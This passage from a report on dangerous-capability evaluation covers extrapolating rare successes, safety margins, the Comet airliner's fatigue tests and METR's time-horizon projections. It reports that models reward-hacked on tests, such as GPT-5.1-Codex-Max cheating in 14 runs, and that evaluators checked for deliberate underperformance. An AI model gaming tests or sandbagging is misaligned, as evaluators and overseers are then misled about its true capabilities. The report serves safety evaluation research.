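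1 − [average of (1 − p)^m]^G

For a fixed number of runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is highest when each run uses a different set-up. But new set-ups also cost money, because someone has to write the prompts and prepare the tools. Suppose a run costs $168, as on Zero Energy, preparing a set-up costs ten times as much, and the budget is $100,000. The table shows the chance of at least one success if the average p is 1%.

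| Runs per set-up | Set-ups | Total runs | Chance if r = 0.5 | Chance if p is 1% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 | 42% | 42% |
| 6 | 37 | 222 | 60% | 89% |
| 20 | 19 | 380 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 23% | 99% |

If p is the same everywhere, the tester should prepare few set-ups and use almost the whole budget on repeats. With r = 0.5 and a beta distribution, six runs per set-up is best, and a tester who made a hundred runs per set-up would probably miss the capability. Three runs per set-up would be best for estimating an average, but they would usually miss the capability in set-ups where p is small but not zero. If every set-up either always works or never does, one run of each is enough.

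A tester looking for the worst case can also give some set-ups more runs than others. A sensible plan is to run many set-ups a few times each, compare how many steps they complete, and then concentrate on the best ones. The final bound should use only new runs of the chosen set-up, because a set-up that looked best in a few runs was probably also lucky. That bound would not cover set-ups that the tester rejected or never thought of.

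Whether to add tasks or configurations depends on the claim. To find out whether a system can break into one particular kind of network, a developer should mostly vary the configuration, since attackers can do the same. To make a claim about company networks in general, the developer needs more tasks, because an attacker can look for the easiest target.

### Data that dangerous-capability tests lack

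A coding benchmark has hundreds of short problems, so differences between problems are easy to measure. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have only one or two long tasks, and the published results for The Last Ones and Zero Energy give about ten attempts per model. We cannot tell from a result such as 3 of 10 whether p was 30% on every attempt or whether the successes depended on something the other attempts lacked. If all the attempts used one set-up, they contain no information about the variance between set-ups.

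Evaluators could get this information by running many set-ups several times each on the same range and publishing the set-up and steps completed for every run. Four set-ups of five runs each would be too few, because an estimated r of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.94, assuming roughly normal scores. Twenty set-ups of five runs each would narrow the interval to between about 0.3 and 0.7. At $168 a run, those 100 runs would cost $16,800, not counting the work of preparing the set-ups.

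The set-ups would need to resemble what attackers might try, because twenty rewordings of one prompt would give too low an r. Evaluators would also have to repeat this for several models, since Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on the same problems. And the r for steps completed may differ from the r for completed attacks. If most set-ups get stuck at the same late step and one has the tool to pass it, the step counts could be similar across set-ups while the chance of finishing differs greatly. To measure that difference, evaluators need a range that the tested models sometimes finish.

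## Whether the tail continues beyond the data

Until a system finishes some runs, any estimate of how often it would finish has to come from runs that fell short. The 1.2% estimate for the twenty invented runs extends the pattern between steps 14 and 26 to step 32. That works only if the same process produces both the moderately good runs and the best ones, so that a run that reaches step 22 differs only in degree from one that finishes. If a run finishes by doing something that no other run does, the lower scores contain no information about how often that happens.

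The extreme-value theorems don't establish whether the tail continues beyond the data, because they describe what happens as the cut-off rises indefinitely. A sample can't show that its own cut-off is high enough for the theorems to apply.

### A shortcut that a hundred runs would miss

Suppose a system uses ordinary strategies in 99.9% of its runs on a 32-step attack, and a share e^(−x/3) of those runs get past step x, treating progress as continuous for simplicity. An ordinary run then completes all 32 steps with probability e^(−32/3), about once in 43,000 runs. In the remaining 0.1% of runs, the system finds a shortcut, such as an administrator's password in a forgotten file, and completes the attack. The true success probability p is therefore about 0.1%, roughly 44 times the rate for ordinary strategies.

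A tester who makes 100 runs has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing the shortcut. In that case all the scores come from an exponential distribution, and an exponential curve will usually fit them well. The table shows how little the shortcut changes the results the tester should expect.

| Steps completed | Expected runs out of 100, ordinary strategies only | Expected runs out of 100, with the shortcut |
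|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| More than 9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| More than 15 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All 32 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

No goodness-of-fit test on a hundred scores can detect an effect expected to appear in only a tenth of a run. If the scores average 3 steps, the fitted curve gives a p of 0.0023%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.013%, but the true value is eight times that limit. For an attacker with a thousand attempts, the curve gives a 2.3% chance of at least one success, but the real chance is 64%.

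About 9% of the time, exactly one of the hundred runs finds the shortcut. The tester then sees one score of 32, far above the rest, and would estimate p at 1% by simple counting, which is ten times the true value.

The zero-success bound after 100 failures is 3.0%. It is far less precise than the 0.013% limit, but it is correct here because it does not depend on how the system succeeds. The 0.013% limit is lower only because it assumes that no rare strategy exists, and the hundred runs cannot rule one out.

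Schwarzer and Niekum give a general formula for this situation. If a rare kind of input makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that m test inputs include none of that kind and N later ones include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a kind of success has probability ε = 0.001 per attempt, the chance that it is absent from m = 100 tests but appears later is 57% over a thousand further attempts and 90% over ten thousand. Depending on ε, this chance can be as high as 72% when an attacker makes ten times as many attempts as the tester, and 95% with a hundred times as many.

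### Three sources of forecast error

The formula comes from an analysis of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, which extends a straight line through the ten highest elicitation scores. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in forecasting the highest later score into three parts.

Part of the forecast error is rank noise. The ten highest scores in any sample are somewhat higher or lower than is typical for their ranks, and extending the line through them magnifies these deviations. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. When the tail is exactly exponential, forecasts of the highest score in 100,000 queries based on 1,000 queries are too high on average, matching the score expected from about 460,000 queries. A better rule for assigning a rarity to each score removes this upward bias, but not the noise.

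Curvature in the tail can also make the forecast wrong. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the highest scores then rise above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

The last part arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of input that appears in deployment. This always lowers the forecast, and there is no limit to how far. Checking that the evaluation and deployment queries are similar overall would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be nearly identical by common measures of distance and still have very different extremes.

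One test of the method used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. In each trial, the line was fitted to a sample of 44 prompts and used to forecast the highest probability in larger samples. There were 200 trials for each of eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast was furthest below the true value, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the Gemma models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

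These factors overstate the typical error, because they come from each model's worst deployment size, and 44 prompts is a small sample. But in other measurements on WildChat, with 5,000 evaluation prompts and a tenfold extension, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including reply length and rated toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum think that several of these scores level off near a ceiling while the line keeps rising. For the probability of an offensive first word, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. So a developer cannot safely assume that the method errs in a known direction, or that a larger sample will steadily improve it.

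### Retraining the model to fit the forecast

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its rare scores easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. They block adjustments aimed at raising a risk score, because training could otherwise make the forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one trial without that block, the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

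The main language-model experiment was a password game, in which a model must not reveal a secret in its instructions. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the others, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which made a typical error about eight times smaller. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which a few rare layouts were full of traps. Training cut the squared error there by a factor of 14, which made a typical error about four times smaller.

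Part of the gain may come from making the model safer. Training the grid agent only to perform better cut the error by a factor of 15, and the password training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic prompts. The first attempts on toxic prompts had ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

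The remedy offers little to an outside evaluator, such as a government institute testing a company's model. Training requires access to the model's weights and risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs. The improved forecast applies only to the retrained model, so the developer would have to release that version. If the weights were open, anyone could train the model further and undo the change. The experiments concerned leaks, offensive words and navigation errors, all of which a developer is happy to suppress. Nobody has shown that the method works for a capability such as hacking, which a developer may want to keep for legitimate users.

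An evaluator who can't retrain the model can use past errors to correct the forecast, but this helped only a little. On toxic prompts, adding a constant cut the squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, and a linear correction cut it by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve instead of a straight line can allow for curvature, but not for a kind of input missing from the data. More tests that imitate ordinary use also have limits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. The evaluator's best option is to search directly for rare kinds of success, using varied set-ups and expert attackers, and to estimate the rate of each kind separately.

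### How many results the tail index needs

An evaluator can try to measure curvature through the tail index, ξ, but the estimate is very noisy. With n exceedances, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n if ξ is above −0.5. For the five exceedances among the twenty runs, the standard error is roughly 0.45.

Zhou used this formula to work out how many exceedances a comparison of two models needs. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

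n ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

The table gives the results for ξ near 0, when the tester counts the top 5% of scores as exceedances.

| Difference in tail index | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

Zhou's pilot experiment compared the toxicity of one model's outputs with and without random noise in the model's inputs, using only 2,000 prompts and therefore 100 exceedances per condition. The tail indices differed by 0.28, which would have looked like a large effect. By the formula, this difference had a standard error of about 0.26, so a gap that size was quite likely to arise by chance. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Even so, the fitted curves passed a goodness-of-fit test in both pilot conditions.

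Before the main runs, Zhou set several checks that any claimed difference between two models had to pass. The table lists each check with a misleading result or unsuitable comparison that it excluded.

| Check | Requirement | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Similar averages and similar worst tenths | The whole 95% interval for each difference lies within a preset band | Five of the six pairs of models |
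| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances per model | The pilot's difference of 0.28 |
| Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the curve at the 5% level | False heavy tails in toxicity scores capped at 1 |
| Stability | The index changes by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moves by two percentage points | A difference of 0.139 that appeared at only one cut-off |

The similarity check tests whether the tail index adds anything to simpler measures, which is stricter than finding no significant difference. The goodness-of-fit check revealed the distortion that the conversion to log-odds removed. The stability check guards against trying several cut-offs and reporting only the most striking result. One model's index had a standard deviation of 0.17 across cut-offs, larger than the apparent difference of 0.139 between it and another model.

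A pair that passed all the checks counted as different only if its estimates differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. None of the six pairs met both conditions. This is fairly weak evidence that the tails are alike, because in simulations with 1,500 exceedances these two rules detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, compared with 90% for a difference of 0.15.

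Zhou also scored the outputs by their improbability under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for every model at every cut-off tried. Some of the highest-scoring outputs were scraps of computer code, standard website text and stray end markers, so the tail mixed different kinds of text. The test could detect this mixture because the odd kinds were common enough to appear among some 1,450 exceedances. It would not have detected a kind absent from the sample, like the shortcut in the invented example.

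For long attack simulations, such sample sizes are expensive. Estimating a single tail index near zero to within 0.1 takes about 384 exceedances. If a quarter of runs count as exceedances, as in the twenty runs, that requires about 1,540 runs, which cost $258,000 at $168 each. If only the top 5% count, it requires about 7,700 runs, which cost $1.3 million.

### Rare delays in computer programs

Software engineers have faced the same question since about 2000, and *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) reviews their methods. A program that controls a car's brakes has to finish each calculation before a deadline. Its worst-case execution time is the longest it can take. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on this time from the program's code and a model of the processor, but this is difficult because modern processors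 are complex. They can instead time the program repeatedly and extrapolate to a running time that it would exceed perhaps once in a million runs.

This works only under conditions that are hard to guarantee. The timings must be independent, but one run can speed up the next by leaving useful data in the processor's fast memory. They must also come from a single distribution. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) explains that timings along one path through a program's code usually follow a smooth distribution, but timings pooled from different paths may not. A rarely taken path corresponds to the shortcut in the attack. Abella and colleagues designed a method that accounts for such mixtures and chooses the settings of the fit automatically, because poor settings make the estimate worse.

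Finally, the measurements must represent the conditions in which the program will run. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) describes earlier advice to control those conditions during testing and to check how well they match real operation. It also warns that allowing only one of the three extreme-value families can produce unsafe estimates. Jones and colleagues made this restriction by choosing the Gumbel family.

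Griffin and Burns, in *Realism in Statistical Analysis of Worst Case Execution Times*, asked whether the method's simplifications could make its predictions unsafe. They questioned its need for independent and identically distributed data, and the Gumbel distribution's assumption that timings vary continuously. They also proposed additional restrictions on its use. The continuity objection applies even more strongly to an attack whose score can only be a whole number from 0 to 32.

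Recent engineering papers make cautious claims about the tail. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) timed a radar system on 10,000 frames in each of its configurations and extrapolated to delays expected once in a million frames, a hundred times rarer than the data could show. All the tail indices were between −0.12 and −0.08, which implies an upper limit on the delay. The extrapolated delays were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds longer than those from a simple rule that adds 5% to the 99.9th-percentile delay. Even so, the paper says its results do not prove that longer delays are impossible. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) goes further and treats extrapolation as invalid if the timings are not independent of each other or the curve fits the sample badly.

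AI evaluators could copy a check from *Statistical-Based WCET Estimation and Validation*, in which Hansen, Hissam and Moreno collected nearly 200 million timings from over 150 software components. They fitted the tail to part of each record and used the rest to see how often later timings exceeded the estimate. But timing a program takes almost no resources compared with running an attack simulation. Engineers can also inspect a program's code for rare paths, whereas nobody can list all the strategies open to a language model.

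### How far to extrapolate

Even if a single mechanism produces the whole tail, the error grows quickly with distance. Suppose that a tester has n exceedances from a nearly exponential tail and wants the probability of a result d times rarer than the highest one observed. With t = ln(n × d), the standard error of the logarithm of that probability is approximately

t × √[1 + (t/2 − 1)²]/√n if the tester estimates the tail index from the same data

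t/√n if the tester already knows that it is zero

The table converts these into the factor by which the estimate could be too high or too low, at 95% confidence.

| Exceedances | 10 times rarer, index estimated | 10 times rarer, index known | 100 times rarer, index estimated | 100 times rarer, index known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 3.9 | 860 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 15 | 2.3 | 98 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 20 | 1.8 |

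A tester who relies only on the new data can reasonably extrapolate by about one order of magnitude, and even that requires more than a thousand exceedances. Extrapolating by two orders would be defensible if tests on many similar systems had already established the tail index, much as fatigue engineers take their estimate of scatter from earlier tests. No one has yet established a tail index this way for dangerous capabilities.

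Published forecasts give little reason to extrapolate further. When Jones and colleagues extended their line by one to three orders of magnitude, the average error was a factor of about 50. Angell and colleagues made reliable predictions, but only for a deployment set 2.3 times as large as their evaluation set.

These limits apply only if the score can keep rising past the highest result, the tail index stays stable when the cut-off moves, and the test conditions match those of the claim. The tester should also check the forecast on held-out results over the same extrapolation distance. Even if all of this holds, the sample may have missed a rare strategy. A high extrapolated estimate is therefore a good reason to test further or add safeguards, but a low one should not replace the zero-success bound.

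The 1.2% estimate for the twenty runs corresponds to about one run in 80, only four times rarer than the best of twenty. This is a modest extrapolation, but it is based on only five exceedances and depends on how the system would complete the last six steps. The records of the best runs offer some evidence about that. If those runs advanced by taking over one account after another, and the remaining steps require more of the same, 1.2% is a reasonable guess. If step 27 needs a technique that none of the twenty runs tried, the step counts provide no basis for an estimate.

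## How large a margin should cover what the test missed

A developer that cannot rule out a stronger result can still keep a margin between the estimated capability and the danger threshold. The margin has to allow for both statistical uncertainty and systematic underestimation. Adding runs reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the underestimation, because a cause such as weak elicitation lowers the result of every run.

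Suppose that evaluators had a record of how far earlier tests fell short. Let b be the average of ln(true level/tested level) in that record, and let s_sys be its standard deviation from case to case. Let s_run be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the score among n runs of the new test. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, the tester covers the true typical level in 95% of cases by multiplying the typical score by

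exp(b + 1.645 × √(s_sys² + s_run²/n))

This resembles the FAA's formula for a scatter factor, with b added for bias. In the twenty invented runs, s_run is 0.584. The table also uses invented values for b (0.405, meaning that tests typically reach two-thirds of the true level) and s_sys (0.5).

| Runs | Factor for chance alone | Factor for chance and systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
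| 20 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 3.4 |

The typical score of the twenty runs (their logarithmic mean) is about 9.6 steps. Multiplying it by 3.5 gives 33.5 steps, just past the end of the 32-step attack, so with better elicitation even an ordinary run might finish. An unlimited number of runs would lower this estimate by only about one step. The estimate depends almost entirely on b and s_sys, and the twenty runs contain no information about either.

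### The fatigue test that misjudged the Comet

Aircraft engineers learned how large a systematic error can be from the de Havilland Comet, which became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in May 1952. At cruising height, the pressure inside the cabin exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch, which engineers called P. The rules at the time required a proof test to 1.33 P, but de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to 2 P. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, both believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

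One of these sections was the front 26 feet of a cabin, which de Havilland loaded about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P. In 1953, when officials began to propose fatigue tests for pressure cabins, the company used the same section for one. By September, a fatigue crack at the corner of a window had ended the test after 18,000 pressurisations, apparently including 2,000 from earlier trials. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights, and that July none had made more than about 800.

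On 10 January 1954, a Comet airliner that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, de Havilland then modified the fleet to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The changes covered fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, which had made 900 flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

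Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank, repeatedly pressurised its cabin, and bent its wings to imitate gusts. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more, a total of 3,060.

An ordinary allowance for scatter would not have corrected the 1953 result. Dividing 18,000 flights by 4.96, the FAA's current factor for one aluminium specimen, gives a safe life of about 3,600 flights. The inquiry's experts expected the strongest cabin to last at least nine times as long as the weakest, but even a factor of 9 gives 2,000 flights. De Havilland would have needed a factor of 20 to cover the aircraft lost near Naples. With the right test, the factor of 4.96 would have been enough, since 3,060 divided by 4.96 is 617 flights, fewer than either lost aircraft had made.

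The earlier pressure tests had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners slightly, because the stress there at 2 P exceeded the aluminium's elastic limit. When the pressure returned to P, those corners carried less stress than those in a new cabin, so fatigue cracks took longer to start. The inquiry called this a "partial explanation". Stiff bulkheads closing off the test section had also altered the stresses near its windows.

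The pressure test had also made the stress look lower than it was. Measurements on the cabin in the tank implied a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a window under normal pressure. De Havilland objected that twice the pressure would then have raised the stress well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000, yet its own section had survived 2 P. But stress does not double with pressure once the metal yields. The metal's stretching let the section pass the test that made the company confident, and it also lengthened the section's life.

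A later experiment helps to separate the causes. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a test of another complete Comet fuselage under cabin pressure alone, without wing loads. The first crack came close to catastrophic failure after 6,042 cycles, about twice the life of the fuselage with wing loads. The table lists the five lives in order.

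| Cabin and loading | Flights or cycles | Times the next life | Likely reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose section loaded earlier to 2 P, pressure only | 18,000 | 3.0 | Earlier loading, bulkheads |
| Complete fuselage, pressure only | 6,042 | 2.0 | No wing loads |
| Complete fuselage, pressure and wing loads | 3,060 | 1.2 | No vibration, take-off or landing loads |
| The same fuselage, estimated life in service | 2,500 | 2.8 | Scatter |
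| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 | | |

The first three ratios multiply to 7.2, so the test's faults may have mattered more than twice as much as the scatter. This comparison is rough because each life comes from a single cabin and scatter affects every ratio. Atkinson and colleagues thought they had too little data for a reliable analysis. They still concluded that simplified loading is likely to overstate life, and that engineers must allow for whatever a test fails to represent.

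De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life. He judged that 18,000 cycles left an ample margin for the effect, and the inquiry found this reasonable given what engineers then knew. But he had no estimate of the effect's size. A hundred more tests on sections loaded to 2 P would have made the result more precise without removing the error.

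The regulators eventually fixed the problem by changing the test. According to the FAA, a British rule of 1956 required manufacturers to test fatigue on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. This removed the largest known bias, so nobody had to guess a factor to correct for it.

### METR's six-month projection

AI evaluators have begun to work out margins too. In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluation considered two dangers: a system that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and a system that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. Because either danger could arise before a public release, METR wanted an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might develop over the following six months.

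METR measures capability by time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times people on most of its tasks, has the system attempt them, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single horizon combines tasks a system always solves with others it never solves. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

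GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. Much of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, so repeating the same tasks would have narrowed the interval only a little.

To project the horizon forward, METR repeatedly resampled its data. Each resample gave an estimate of the model's horizon and of how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model internally 60 days earlier, so it started each projection from that earlier date. It then took the value that 97.5% of the projections for April 2026 fell below, which was 13 hours 25 minutes.

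METR compared its projections with a limit of 20 hours, without claiming that a system becomes dangerous at exactly that point. It argued that a system below the limit would still fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, while speeding up research tenfold would require automating almost all engineering. Checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, so people could not review everything and still work ten times faster. METR also expected systems to do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, which gave the conclusion some extra margin.

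A 50% horizon is less suitable for dangers where one success is enough. If METR's fitted curve holds for longer tasks, the two horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply a success rate of about 16% on a 20-hour task. With the same slope, the projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes implies about 42%. There was little direct evidence on such tasks. The final model and an earlier checkpoint failed all ten combined attempts at two long projects, but ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%.

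METR also had to consider errors that no amount of resampling would reveal. It asked OpenAI to confirm, among other things, that

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the results fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted them;
- OpenAI had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically;
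- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work.

METR assumed that these statements were true but did not verify them. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, and had the right to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. Part of the margin still depends on statements from a company with an interest in the result, much as the safety of the Comet depended on its maker's account of the test section.

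### Checking the projection against later models

By early 2026, METR had moved to a larger set of tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives METR's figures for two Anthropic models as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. The second figure exceeds the 13 hours 25 minutes METR had projected as an upper value for April.

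This does not show the projection was wrong, because it applied only to OpenAI's models and the older tasks. But a reader who took it as a limit for the whole industry would have been proved wrong within five months. A government that wants to know when new safeguards will be needed has to follow the fastest developer, which may not be the one an evaluator has just tested.

METR warns beside its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks therefore can't establish whether a system with a horizon near 20 hours is below a 20-hour limit. This weakness was already visible in November 2025 from METR's calculation for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The imaginary agent's horizon came to about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven problematic tasks. A margin is of little use if the test stops giving meaningful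 results before the system reaches the limit.

### Scoring rules that outweigh sampling error

Some systems get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reviewers judged that the model had cheated in 14. METR counted those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from 6 to 10 hours.

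The choice mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's post on that model gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the sampling interval was only 2.2 times the estimate.

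Small changes in scoring can greatly change the estimate of a long horizon because few tasks are long enough to determine it. If a system succeeds at most of those long tasks, the curve falls to 50% only beyond the longest ones, and reclassifying a few runs can move that point a long way.

When a system cheats on a run, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure gives a low estimate of its capability, and counting it as a success gives a high one. For a worst-case estimate, the tester should report both figures, then fix the scoring and repeat the affected runs, because a margin wide enough to cover a 24-fold difference would restrict almost any system. In a security test, the cheating may itself be the result that matters, because a system that breaks into the scoring software has demonstrated a real intrusion even though it failed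 the assigned task.

### What rules and developers require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers who sign the code to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three uncertainties: capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may not have drawn out the system's full ability, and users may get around the safeguards. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two developers with the same test results could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

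Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should give a warning while a model's effective compute was still at most one-sixth of the level at which it would become dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not become dangerous before the next.

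A compute buffer is easy to check, but it doesn't cover gains that need no further training, such as those GPT-4 Turbo got from the Naptime scaffolding. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with a version built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds meant to give a warning if a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests.

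When a developer argues for its margin case by case, outsiders can judge the margin only if the developer publishes the parts of the calculation: the interval, the assumed growth until the next test, and the allowance for weak elicitation. METR's evaluation states the first two, but it handles elicitation through checks and assurances and gives no number for it.

### One margin worked through

An illustrative calculation, which differs from METR's method, starts from the upper end of the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 350 minutes (5.8 hours). If horizons double every four months, six months of growth multiplies this by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, which gives 16.5 hours. METR's figure is lower, at 13 hours 25 minutes, partly because METR combined the uncertainties in one resampling procedure instead of assuming the worst for each.

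With a limit of 20 hours, the calculation leaves a margin of only a factor of 1.2 to cover everything the test missed. METR's own checks show that this margin could easily disappear.

| Treatment of the results | Estimated horizon | Upper end of interval | Upper end after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 2.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Cheating counted as success | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | 28 hours |
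| Cheating counted as success, seven problematic tasks removed | 5.3 hours | 17.4 hours | 49 hours |

The last two rows are deliberately pessimistic, since METR was confident that the 14 runs had cheated. But removing the seven tasks alone raised the estimate by 28%. If the upper end rose by the same proportion, it would be about 21 hours after six months instead of 16.5. A 60-day head start would have a larger effect, multiplying the 16.5 hours by 1.4 to give 23.

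Slower growth or a larger test would leave more of the margin to cover systematic errors such as weak elicitation. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they had over a longer period, the figure after six months would be 10.6 hours instead of 16.5. If the test instead had enough tasks to make the statistical uncertainty negligible, and the estimate stayed at 2.7 hours, the 16.5 hours would fall to about 7.6, leaving a factor of 2.6 for weak elicitation.

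It is harder to set a margin for imperfect elicitation. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other kinds of supporting software, and both appeared to do worse than its own. These checks make a large shortfall from too few tokens or poor software less likely, but they provide little evidence about methods nobody has tried. METR also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts and found none, but acknowledged that its evidence on this point was weak.

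### The cost of a wrong margin

If a developer can put a cost on a false alarm and on a missed danger, it should add safeguards once the probability that the system is above the danger threshold reaches

cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The next table applies this rule to the invented errors from the start of the section, with twenty runs. The last column converts each factor into time, assuming that the measured capability doubles every four months.

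| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Accepted chance of a miss | Margin factor | How much earlier safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.0 | 6 months |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.0 | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 12 months |

Treating a missed danger as a hundred times more serious adds only about five months to the margin, because the calculation assumes that large errors are very rare. With these inputs, a 24-fold underestimate should occur less than once in ten million tests, yet METR's scoring rules alone produced a gap of that size for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who saw such a gap would have to use a much larger s_sys or, better, fix the test.

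A bad result sometimes calls for a redesign rather than a wide margin, as the Comet shows. Applying a factor of 4.96 to the tank test result would have limited each aircraft to about 600 flights, too few for any airline to operate it. De Havilland had planned for 10,000. The company instead proposed thicker metal around the cabin and redesigned windows, which lengthened the aircraft's life by lowering the stress. The narrow margin had led to 56 deaths in the two accidents, and the Comet did not return to commercial service for four years.

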